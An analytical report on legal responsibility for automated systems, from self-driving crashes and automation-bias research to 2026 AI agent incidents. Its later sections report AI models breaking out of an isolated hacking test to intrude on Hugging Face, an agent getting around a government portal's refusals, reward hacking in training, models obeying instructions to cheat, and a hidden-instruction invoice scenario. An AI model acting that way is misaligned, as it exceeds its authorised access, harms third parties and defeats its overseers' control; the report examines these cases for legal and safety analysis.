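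The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at 44 miles an hour. The software classified her first as a vehicle and then as an unknown object, switched between the two several times, and later classified her as a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was walking steadily towards the car's path. It predicted that unknown objects would stay still and that a vehicle or bicycle in the next lane would continue along that lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had not programmed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

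With 1.5 seconds left before impact, the software planned to steer around the pedestrian. Three-tenths of a second later, it placed her directly in front of the car, and steering around her was no longer possible. Uber had programmed a one-second pause before any emergency braking because it worried that false alarms would make its cars brake violently. During the pause, the software could check the hazard or Vasquez, the backup driver, could take over, but the system did not warn her that the pause had begun.

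When the pause ended, the car was 0.2 seconds from Herzberg. The hardest braking Uber allowed could no longer prevent the collision, and Uber had programmed the car not to brake hard if that would only make a collision less severe. The car instead sounded an alert and prepared to slow down gradually. Vasquez turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour, and braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

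The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The companies thought that the two sets of radar would interfere and that the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its own system switched on. The car missed her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. Volvo had an interest in the result and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, but a British research centre repeated the scene with a motorised dummy and also found that the car either stopped in time or slowed considerably.

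Vasquez could have prevented the crash too. A camera inside the car showed her looking down towards the centre console for about a third of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds. According to the NTSB, she was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down 6 seconds before the impact and up again about 1 second before it. The investigators calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start braking in time.

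Vasquez told them that she had been using the car's tablet, but its data showed no sign of this. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that her lawyers gave a different account at her sentencing five years later. They said she had been looking at work messages on a company phone while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat, so by either account she was not watching the road.

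Uber had good reason to expect such a lapse. Vasquez had already completed the route 73 times with the car driving, and Uber's fleet had covered it about 50,000 times. The NTSB cited research showing that people get worse at noticing a machine's failures as those failures become rarer. Uber had put two employees in each car until about five months before the crash, when it gave the driver a tablet for recording events and removed the second employee. It filmed its drivers, but supervisors said they rarely watched the recordings.

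The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's weak risk assessment, poor supervision of drivers and lack of measures against complacency. It also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

### One criminal conviction and the moral crumple zone

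Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family. The local prosecutors had worked with the company before, so they asked Sheila Polk, the chief prosecutor of another Arizona county, to decide whether to charge anyone. Polk (2019) replied, without giving reasons, that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. She recommended that the police ask an expert what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen.

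In September 2020 prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. As NHPR reported, the prosecutor argued that Vasquez had only one job, to keep her eyes on the road. Her lawyer said that Uber shared the blame because it had sent her out without a second employee, which meant a crash was bound to happen eventually.

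*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares people in this position to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. An operator who had limited control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation. One example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators made the accident worse by shutting off pumps that supplied cooling water, and news reports blamed human error. But the control room had no direct display of the water level, and the instrument the operators relied on was misleading.

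Elish does not claim that this always happens. In the 1980s a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses while indicating that it had delivered no dose. By the time the accidents became widely known, investigators had traced the fault to the machine's software, and the blame fell on the manufacturer. Elish also writes about public blame, not legal liability.

The Tempe crash only partly fits her idea. She wrote before the final NTSB report, when it was still unclear whether Vasquez had been looking at the car's own screen. The later evidence shows that Vasquez had a real chance to save Herzberg's life and missed it because she was doing something Uber's rules prohibited. Vasquez therefore deserved some of the blame, and she had more control than the operators at Three Mile Island did.

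The idea does explain why the outcome can still seem unfair. Uber's staff decided that the car would not brake hard in some emergencies and that the driver would get no early warning and would work alone. Vasquez controlled the last few seconds, but Uber had made Herzberg's safety depend on them, and it was better placed to foresee that a driver would stop paying attention. Only Vasquez was convicted. Like many of the airlines in Elish and Hwang's study of autopilot cases, Uber paid compensation while the operator took the personal blame.

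### Whether attentive people notice failures

Vasquez was not watching the road, so her case does not show what a more careful supervisor could have done. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor and colleagues at Volvo tested this on a track with 76 volunteers, who supervised a car that steered and controlled its speed very reliably. After about half an hour, the car in front moved aside to reveal an obstacle, either a stationary car or a large rubbish bag, that the automated car would not avoid. Twenty-one people, or 28 per cent, hit it even though they were looking at it. Reminders had kept their eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but many had expected the car to deal with the obstacle.

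A camera that checks where drivers are looking would catch a lapse like Vasquez's but not this one, because these drivers saw the danger but did not realise that they had to act.

Older laboratory experiments show that reliability and workload affect how well people supervise automation. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, gave volunteers several flight-simulation tasks while an automated system monitored the engines. The volunteers noticed about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about 82 per cent when its reliability kept changing. Volunteers who only had to monitor the engines did much better, so divided attention was part of the problem.

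*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people flying a simulated aircraft with and without a computer aid, and found both forms of automation bias. Both groups had reliable gauges. People with the aid responded to 59 per cent of the events it missed, while people without it responded to 97 per cent of the same events. When the aid recommended a wrong action, people followed it about 65 per cent of the time, although the gauges showed that it was wrong.

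In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), Baum, Kiener and colleagues argue that people find monitoring the hardest part of supervision to do well over time, because their attention drifts and they get used to odd behaviour. They draw on the engineer Thomas Sheridan, who divided a supervisor's work into planning the task, instructing the machine, monitoring it, intervening and learning from the result. As machines do more by themselves, the supervisor's useful work shifts to planning beforehand and reviewing afterwards. The argument is philosophical and the paper reports no new experiment, but it fits the Tempe crash. Uber could have done more to protect Herzberg by changing the braking rules or reviewing its recordings than by reminding Vasquez to concentrate.

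### Whether reviewers correct a machine's mistakes

Doctors reviewing a chatbot's advice have more time than a driver, but errors in the advice can still make their diagnoses less accurate. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with a chatbot's advice available. Half received correct advice throughout, and the others received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The first group averaged 84.9 per cent and the second 73.3 per cent.

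If the doctors had judged every case independently, the two groups should have scored about the same. The gap therefore shows that bad advice influenced them, despite their training. It does not show that they would have been better off without the chatbot, because both groups used it.

Another experiment suggests that the design of the review affects how well people catch errors. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues asked 2,784 people to check an AI system's suggestions in a data-labelling task. Participants who had to supply a correction whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong were more likely to accept wrong suggestions. People who were sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably than those who thought well of it. An organisation that requires staff to do extra work for each objection should therefore expect fewer objections, whether or not the machine is right.

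*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better working alone. Combining them tended to help when the people were better at the task than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better. Adding a human reviewer is thus most useful where the reviewer knows something the machine does not. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will set a less demanding condition, roughly that a competent person be part of the process.

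### Blame, and cheating through a machine

*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020) examines how people divide blame. Participants read about cars with a main driver and a second driver who could override the first, and either could be a person or a machine. In some stories, only the second driver made a mistake, by overriding a safe course and steering into a pedestrian. In others, both made mistakes, because the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the second failed to intervene.

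When only one driver made a mistake, participants mostly blamed that driver, whether it was a person or a machine. When a person and a machine both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less. The researchers feared that juries would therefore do too little about faulty software, and suggested that national rules set the safety standard instead.

Handing a task to a machine can also change what people are willing to ask for. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Nature, 2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues had people report die rolls and paid them more for higher numbers. About 95 per cent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. About three-quarters were honest when they delegated the reporting to a machine and had to write explicit rules for it, such as what to report after rolling a two. Only 12 to 16 per cent were honest when they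 just set the machine's dial between accuracy and profit.

The dial let people profit from a false report without asking for one. Someone who chooses only "more profit" leaves no evidence like the instructions Michael Coscia gave his programmer, and may find it easier not to think about how the machine will earn it. In another experiment, people and AI models received written instructions to cheat. Fewer than half of the people obeyed fully dishonest instructions, but the models usually did. A machine can therefore replace an employee who might have refused. Explicitly banning cheating in that particular task made the models more honest, while general appeals to ethics had much less effect.

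None of these experiments can measure how often supervisors fail at work. The researchers planted errors far more often than a good machine makes them, which could make participants more suspicious than a real supervisor would be. But a doctor treating a real patient has much more reason to check than one reading a written case. Most participants in the driving and flying experiments had at most hours of practice, while Vasquez had months. Misreporting a die roll had no identifiable victim, and nobody risked losing a job or going to prison. The experiments are better evidence of which arrangements make people less careful or less honest than of how large the effect would be in a bank or a car.

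### A third of the blame for Tesla

In 2025 a federal jury in Florida divided responsibility for a fatal crash between Tesla and a careless driver. On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving home to Key Largo in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. He was pressing the accelerator, which took the car to 62 miles an hour. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck two people standing nearby. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

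McGee admitted that he had been responsible for driving safely and that nothing had blocked his view. The case against Tesla concerned what its system had allowed. According to the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025), the car had detected the stop sign, the end of the road, the Chevrolet and a pedestrian, but gave no warning of them and did not brake. The owner's manual said drivers should use automatic steering only on highways and limited-access roads, but Tesla let them switch it on elsewhere.

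Tesla also had records of McGee's earlier behaviour. In the three months he owned the car, he had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattention. He often responded by pulling over, putting the car into park and then back into drive, and continuing with Autopilot on. Tesla did not significantly restrict his use of Autopilot.

Tesla asked the judge, Beth Bloom, to decide the case without a trial, because McGee had admitted that he was at fault. Stempel (2025) reported that she refused. She ruled that a jury had enough evidence to find that defects in Autopilot were a "substantial factor" in the injuries, and that McGee's carelessness did not automatically make him solely responsible, particularly as he said he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision. But she dismissed the claims that the car had a manufacturing defect and that Tesla had negligently misrepresented it.

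In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible for the crash. The Daily Record's *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash* (2026) puts the compensation at $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had already settled with the estate and Angulo. An earlier jury had cleared Tesla over another fatal Autopilot crash, but the driver in that case had been drinking, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. Benavides Leon and Angulo were bystanders who had never agreed to rely on the car.

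The verdict is not yet final. Insurance Journal (2026) reported in February that Bloom had refused to overturn it because the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. On 9 November, it was still asking the court to set the verdict aside, arguing that McGee's recklessness had caused the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

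In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026), business groups supporting Tesla respond to the claimants' argument that the car should have had three more features: a block on using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane. The groups argue that none of these was standard in 2019, and that Florida law judges a product by the knowledge available when it was made. They add that braking for objects outside the lane could cause a crash if the car stopped for something not in its way. They fear that companies will avoid new safety features if including one exposes them to liability for leaving out others.

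That argument is persuasive about braking, which carries its own danger, but much less so about the block on unsuitable roads. Tesla already told drivers in its manual to avoid those roads, so a block would have enforced a limit that Tesla had chosen itself. The system could also distinguish them from other roads, because it normally limited its speed to 45 miles an hour when it was not on a highway or limited-access road.

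Tesla has a stronger argument on causation. The claimants' experts accepted that blocking Autopilot would not have stopped McGee from accelerating, and that he might have reached for his phone anyway. But a driver is probably more willing to look down for several seconds if he believes the car will stop by itself. The claimants told the appeal court that the jury had heard enough evidence to find that McGee was misled about Autopilot's safety (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026). An association of claimants' lawyers also disputes the warning about innovation, arguing that liability encourages companies to make safer products (Curley, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*, 2026).

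The jury divided blame fairly closely in line with how much control each party had. McGee was better placed than Tesla to prevent the crash in the last five seconds, as the claimants themselves accepted. Over the previous three months, Tesla could see the pattern of misuse and change what the software allowed. Jurors put most of the responsibility on the human, as Awad and colleagues would have predicted, but the $200 million in punitive damages does not suggest that they underreacted to faulty software. They had also heard far more evidence than people who read a short story in an experiment.

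### Britain's authorised companies

A jury can divide blame only after someone has been hurt, and neither the driver nor the company can be sure beforehand how it will do so. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 instead assigns responsibility for the driving in advance. The government can authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without a person controlling it or watching the road in order to intervene. Each authorised vehicle must have a company, called the authorised self-driving entity, that is responsible for how it drives.

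Some authorised cars will still need a licensed person on board, whom the Act calls the user-in-charge. While the car is driving itself, that person generally commits no offence because of how it drives. If it runs a red light, the regulator can order the company to correct the problem, fine it or withdraw its authorisation. The user-in-charge remains responsible for matters such as insurance and seat belts, and must take over when the car issues a proper request. The protection ends once the time allowed for taking over has passed, so the length and clarity of the warning are important.

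Under an earlier statute, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer pays when an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, so victims do not have to wait for the company and the user to settle who is responsible. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer.

The 2024 Act would not have protected Vasquez or McGee. Vasquez's job was to watch the road and intervene, and McGee's car was level 2, so British law would treat both as drivers. But the Act makes it an offence to market an unauthorised vehicle in a way that could lead people to think it can drive itself. This is relevant to Tesla, which had released a commercial stating that the person in the driver's seat was there only "for legal reasons".

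The Act also does not make the company guilty of the offence that a human driver would have committed. A death might lead to regulatory penalties, or to prosecution if managers had given the regulator false safety information, but there may be no equivalent of a charge of causing death by careless driving. Replacing the driver's liability with regulation seems reasonable if the regulator is well informed and willing to suspend a large company's fleet. Otherwise, the Act will have removed that liability without putting much in its place. The system is still untested because the government planned to bring it fully into force only in the second half of 2027.

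The government must set safety principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. That standard is higher than the average driver's, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones.

### Waymo's crash figures

Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving project, runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. Elish recounts that the project gave up on having a person take over in difficult situations because its engineers did not think they could make the handover work.

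In November 2026 Fortune reported Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to the end of June. According to the analysis, Waymo's cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have been over the same distance. This is good evidence that a car can be safer without a human driver, at least on the roads where Waymo operates.

The figures come from Waymo, which has a stake in them, and they depend on its estimate of how often people would have crashed on similar roads. That estimate requires adjustments that another researcher might make differently, because police records miss many minor human crashes while Waymo has to report its own. The distance is also too short for a confident comparison of deaths. American drivers kill roughly 1.3 people per 100 million miles, so average drivers would have caused only three or four deaths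 over this distance.

An injury rate also leaves out dangerous behaviour that hurts no one. On 11 November California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said there had been no collisions or injuries. A person in the driver's seat might well have stopped at the closure.

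The comparison also does not isolate the effect of removing the driver, because it measures one company's whole system, including its sensors, maps, choice of roads and remote staff, against ordinary people in ordinary cars. Uber's car in Tempe had no comparable safety record, and removing Vasquez would have taken away Herzberg's only remaining protection.

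## AI agents that act beyond their instructions, 2024 to 2026

Unlike a self-driving car or a trading program, an AI agent has no fixed job. Reed and colleagues distinguish the goal, which only the user can set, from the solution, which the user leaves to the agent. In working out that solution, the agent may use websites, e-mail accounts, payment systems and other programs that the user never had in mind. It can also change its plan along the way and hand parts of the work to other AI systems.

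Suppose the fund's office manager asks an agent to cut the firm's software spending. The agent might cancel a data service the traders need, accept a supplier's new terms, or open a colleague's account to see what she pays for. The firm can set limits on trades because its trading program always fails by making a bad trade, but the manager would struggle even to list what the agent might do.

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic asked its model Claude to run an office vending machine at a profit. Claude sold metal cubes for less than they cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. In a later trial at the Wall Street Journal, it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. People talked Claude into bad deals much as the Oslo day traders had manipulated Timber Hill's program, and in both cases whoever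 had deployed the program bore the loss.

Users can often make an agent ask before each step, but many choose not to. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, from February 2026, found that new users of its coding agent let it run without approving each action in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, which suggests that they had moved from approving its work to watching it. These users were all writing software with one product, and the figures may be quite different for other tasks, such as planning a holiday.

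### The airline and its chatbot

The best-known early case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), involved a chatbot that only answered questions. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It told him that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days, but its answer linked to a page stating that the airline gave no reductions after travel. Moffatt bought his tickets and applied in time, but Air Canada refused his claim.

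Moffatt took Air Canada to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, and that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

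The ruling binds no other court, and it left open the difficult question of whether a company is liable when its chatbot gives wrong information despite careful testing. Moffatt's claim was for negligence, and he won because the tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The airline had offered no evidence about how the chatbot worked. A company that could show months of careful testing would have a better defence.

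### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that the company never meant to release. OpenAI had turned off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and ran the test in an environment supposed to be isolated. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that the models had reached the internet, inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, might have the test's answers, and broken into its systems to get them. Hugging Face's staff detected the intrusion and stopped it.

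The models attacked Hugging Face without being told to. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which summarises a technical report OpenAI published in August. They also broke into part of OpenAI's own network.

OpenAI had warnings before the intrusion. About two months earlier, an internal team saw agents accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents moving through the network, but the staff on duty decided the test did not need to stop. OpenAI also found that it had sometimes rewarded models in training for finishing a task by exploiting a weakness in their environment. Dou and colleagues' simulated traders had learned to collude in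 a similar way, from rewards that depended only on the result and not on how they reached it.

### The Medicare portal

On 18 June, a month before the Hugging Face intrusion, another OpenAI agent entered an Australian government system while researching public spending on medicines. The system was a statistics portal run by Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. The portal refused some of the agent's requests, and the agent found a way around the refusals. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said it "didn't accept 'no' for an answer" (Information Age, *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*).

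The agent opened public and non-public files. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files*, it also wrote files to an internal server. Neither OpenAI nor the government found evidence that it had accessed patients' records, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact relatively minor.

OpenAI said it discovered the breach in August, during a review that followed the Hugging Face intrusion, but it did not tell the government until 10 September. The government had not noticed the breach on its own in those 12 weeks, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the official investigation would also examine why.

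### Whether OpenAI was negligent

OpenAI built the models, set up the test and ran it, so it was developer, deployer and user at once. If Hugging Face sued OpenAI for negligence, the case would therefore avoid the usual difficulty with AI systems, which is that one company knows about the danger and another controls the machine.

Foreseeability would also favour Hugging Face. OpenAI was deliberately testing whether its models could break into computers, with safeguards reduced, and had isolated them because it recognised the danger that they would get out. OpenAI might reply that nobody could have predicted an attack on that company for that reason. Under the approach in *Hughes*, that would not matter, because an intrusion into somebody's computers is the kind of harm that the isolation was meant to prevent.

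Hugging Face could argue that OpenAI breached its duty of care by not pausing the test to investigate the alarm of 27 June. A pause would have delayed OpenAI's research somewhat, a small burden compared with the damage that models trained in hacking could do outside the test. OpenAI has conceded that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner. That is not an admission of negligence, because a court would judge the decision by what the staff knew at the time, and they may have seen many false alarms. On causation, Hugging Face would argue that a proper investigation in June would have exposed the weakness that the models used in July.

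The type of loss might be a greater obstacle than any of this. Neither OpenAI nor the press has reported any physical damage to Hugging Face. The company had to investigate and to repair its systems, and outsiders copied private code. American and English courts are reluctant to compensate strangers for purely financial loss caused by negligence. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court refused to let local businesses recover income they had lost when a huge gas leak forced residents to leave the neighbourhood. Hugging Face could argue that the models interfered with its own machines, whereas the leak only drove away the businesses' customers.

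A negligence claim over the Medicare portal would be much weaker. The agent had permission to use the internet, so OpenAI had less reason to expect trouble, and the harm was slight. The government complained mainly about the delay in being told.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion. He claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by making misleading statements about how safely it tested its models. He also claims that the testing was a public nuisance, meaning something that harms a community or a considerable number of people. Bringing these claims rather than one for negligence lets the state act on a danger to the public without showing that a particular victim lost money.

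Much of the case still depends on foreseeability. Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had chosen to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* adds that he relies on the warnings the company missed and on its own public statements, over nearly a decade, about the risk of cyberattacks by AI. Knowledge of danger also mattered in 2017, when a California appeal court upheld a public nuisance judgment against companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing that it was dangerous.

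According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state alleges that about 700 agents took part in the attack over two and a half days, and that OpenAI reported losing control of agents more than 80 times in testing. Not all of those cases were attacks on other companies. The state wants each defendant to pay $2,500 per violation. If each case counted as one violation, a defendant would owe only $200,000 for 80 of them. The total would be far higher if the court counted every customer who saw a misleading statement, but an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the fines.

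Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singled the company out for a problem every major AI lab had identified. He also pointed to the technical reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. The first argument could hurt OpenAI as much as help it, because a problem known to the whole industry is easier to foresee. Common practice is also not a complete defence to negligence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios, but Judge Learned Hand held that a whole trade can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. No court has yet ruled on California's claims.

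### Breaking in without intending to

A person who did what the models did would probably have committed a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American law against hacking. It punishes anyone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation and obtains information from it. Victims who lose at least $5,000 in a year can also sue under it.

The models cannot commit this offence, because they are not legal persons. OpenAI is one, but a prosecutor would have to attribute an employee's intention to it, and the employees meant the models to attack targets inside the test, not to enter Hugging Face's computers. Some offences in the Act cover reckless or even accidental damage, but they also require intentional access. Australia's offence of unauthorised access to restricted data similarly requires that the person intended the access and knew it was unauthorised.

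The alarm in June may show that OpenAI's staff were careless, and perhaps reckless, but it does not fill this gap because it concerned activity in OpenAI's own network. A prosecutor would have a much better case against a company that saw its agents entering other people's systems and let them continue, just as Bathaee's trader might be wilfully blind if he noticed the cancelled orders and did nothing.

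### Amazon v. Perplexity

The first federal appeals court to apply the Act to an AI agent had to decide who "accesses" a website when the agent visits it for a user. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet with an optional agent, the Assistant. A user might ask the Assistant to find and buy a kettle on Amazon. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the next step. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly.

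Amazon had told Perplexity that its agents were not welcome on Amazon's site. Perplexity chose not to label the Assistant's visits as those of an AI agent, a label that would have let Amazon block them. Amazon sued in November 2025, and in March 2026 a judge temporarily barred the Assistant from the site, after saying the decision was a close call.

Amazon argued that Perplexity was responsible for what the Assistant did, because Perplexity's servers directed it. Perplexity replied that the Assistant was ordinary software, with no intention apart from its user's. At the hearing in June, Stockopedia reported, Judge John Hinderaker asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?" Another judge, Eric Tung, suggested that the user might be handing Perplexity a key to Amazon's computers. Tung thought much of the case depended on finding the right analogy.

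The Ninth Circuit ruled for Perplexity on 4 August. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, Smith (2026) wrote for all three judges that the Assistant is a tool, however advanced, and that the Act applies only to people and organisations. It was the customer who used the tool to enter Amazon's computers. Perplexity received pictures and sent instructions, but that alone did not count as entering.

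The judges found little help in earlier cases. In 2016 the same court had held Power Ventures liable for sending messages through its users' Facebook accounts after Facebook told it to stop. But nobody had disputed that Power Ventures was the one gaining access, so the court had assumed it. Another case involved a browser extension that only copied what Facebook sent to its users, whereas the Assistant clicks and buys.

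The judges were also wary because the Act is mainly a criminal law, and American courts read ambiguous criminal statutes in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity was hacking Amazon, its customers might be guilty of helping, and the judges doubted that Congress meant to make criminals of people who shop with an agent.

The decision is narrow. It lifted a temporary order based on the evidence so far, and Amazon's case continues. Smith left open whether a company might control an agent closely enough to be the one gaining access. He also wrote that the court had not decided whether Perplexity could escape other claims, including tort claims, and that the legal understanding of agents would change with the technology. Amazon can still forbid agents in the terms its customers accept. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that in September the court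 rejected another attempt by Amazon to restore the ban.

The law firm Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) says the ruling could protect AI developers. The ruling fits the old principle that a machine's acts belong to whoever sets it going, and it makes sense when the customer asked for exactly what the agent did. It gives less guidance for cases where an agent does something its user never asked for. If the Assistant had broken into another shopper's account to find a discount code, the customer would not have intended that, and Perplexity could argue that it had not gained access. The hacking law might then apply to nobody, and the other shopper would have to rely on the tort claims that the court left open.

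### Why each incident makes the next more foreseeable

Before May 2026, a company could plausibly say that it did not expect an agent to break into someone else's computers. By the end of August, OpenAI had published an account of its models doing so, and Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during tests. A developer that ran a similar test in December with similar safeguards would struggle to argue that it did not expect a break-in.

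In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) extend this argument to companies that only use agents. They argue that, given the published incidents, a company "knows or ought to know" of such harm. Under the broad approach in *Hughes*, an agent's unpredictability is then part of the risk that the company should foresee. Australian law treats a risk as foreseeable unless it is far-fetched or fanciful, and this test is easy to meet for a risk that a prime minister has addressed at a press conference. Blycha and colleagues conclude that a responsible director could not authorise an agent without measures to limit and withdraw its authority. They have an interest in this conclusion because they are proposing their own registration system to provide those measures.

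The argument is convincing for developers but harder to apply to ordinary users. The Hugging Face models were taking a hacking test with weakened safeguards, so a shop that uses an agent to answer emails might fairly say that it learned nothing about its own agent from that test. The Medicare breach is more relevant to the shop because that agent was only looking up statistics when it got around the portal's refusal. Any company that sends an agent to collect information from others' websites can now expect the same thing to happen.

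How quickly an incident becomes public also affects who could have foreseen the next one. OpenAI staff had seen warning signs by late May, but other companies could learn nothing from the Medicare breach until Albanese announced it in September. Another company whose agent did the same in July could therefore still plead ignorance.

A negligence rule gives companies a reason not to look too closely at their agents in use, just as it does with testing before release. Reed and colleagues add that evidence gathered to meet one regulator's monitoring requirements can expose a firm to action by others. A court can reduce the advantage of ignorance by treating a lack of monitoring as carelessness in itself, and the events of 2026 would give it good grounds for doing so.

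### Knowledge and control along the supply chain

OpenAI held every role in the Hugging Face intrusion, but in most commercial uses of agents, different companies hold them. Suppose an agent at the fund reads a supplier's invoice that contains hidden instructions to pay a criminal's account, and follows them. The model's developer may know from testing that hidden text can mislead the model. Another company adapted the model into an accounts service and connected it to the bank. The fund decided how much the agent could pay without approval.

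Reed and colleagues give three reasons why the fund may not know about the danger. The developer may have kept its test results confidential. It may have created the weakness without noticing. Or the danger may come from the combination of the model and what it is connected to, because a model that is easily misled does little harm until somebody connects it to a bank account. In the last case, each company may have made a reasonable choice.

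Reed and colleagues would still hold the regulated firm primarily responsible, since it runs the service in which the agent works, but they also want regulators to have power over the suppliers. In British finance, ministers can already designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system. The supplier must then carry out tests and report to regulators each year. Reed and colleagues expect the few large AI developers to become candidates for designation. The power is meant for failures that could disrupt the whole financial system, so it would do little about a single fraudulent invoice.

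Courts can sometimes apply existing law to a supplier. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal judge in California allowed a claim to proceed that Workday, whose software screened job applicants, had acted as the employers' agent in the legal sense. If the claim succeeds, a rejected applicant can hold both the supplier and the employer liable for discrimination.

The Mills Review, which Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published in 2026, considers the long-term effect of AI on retail financial services. Reed and colleagues quote its warning of a gap between the outcomes of AI decisions and the regulator's ability to find a responsible party, or a person with meaningful control. The FCA had earlier suggested that it was unlikely to accept an AI system's autonomy as an excuse. The review leaves that question to future reform of the liability rules.

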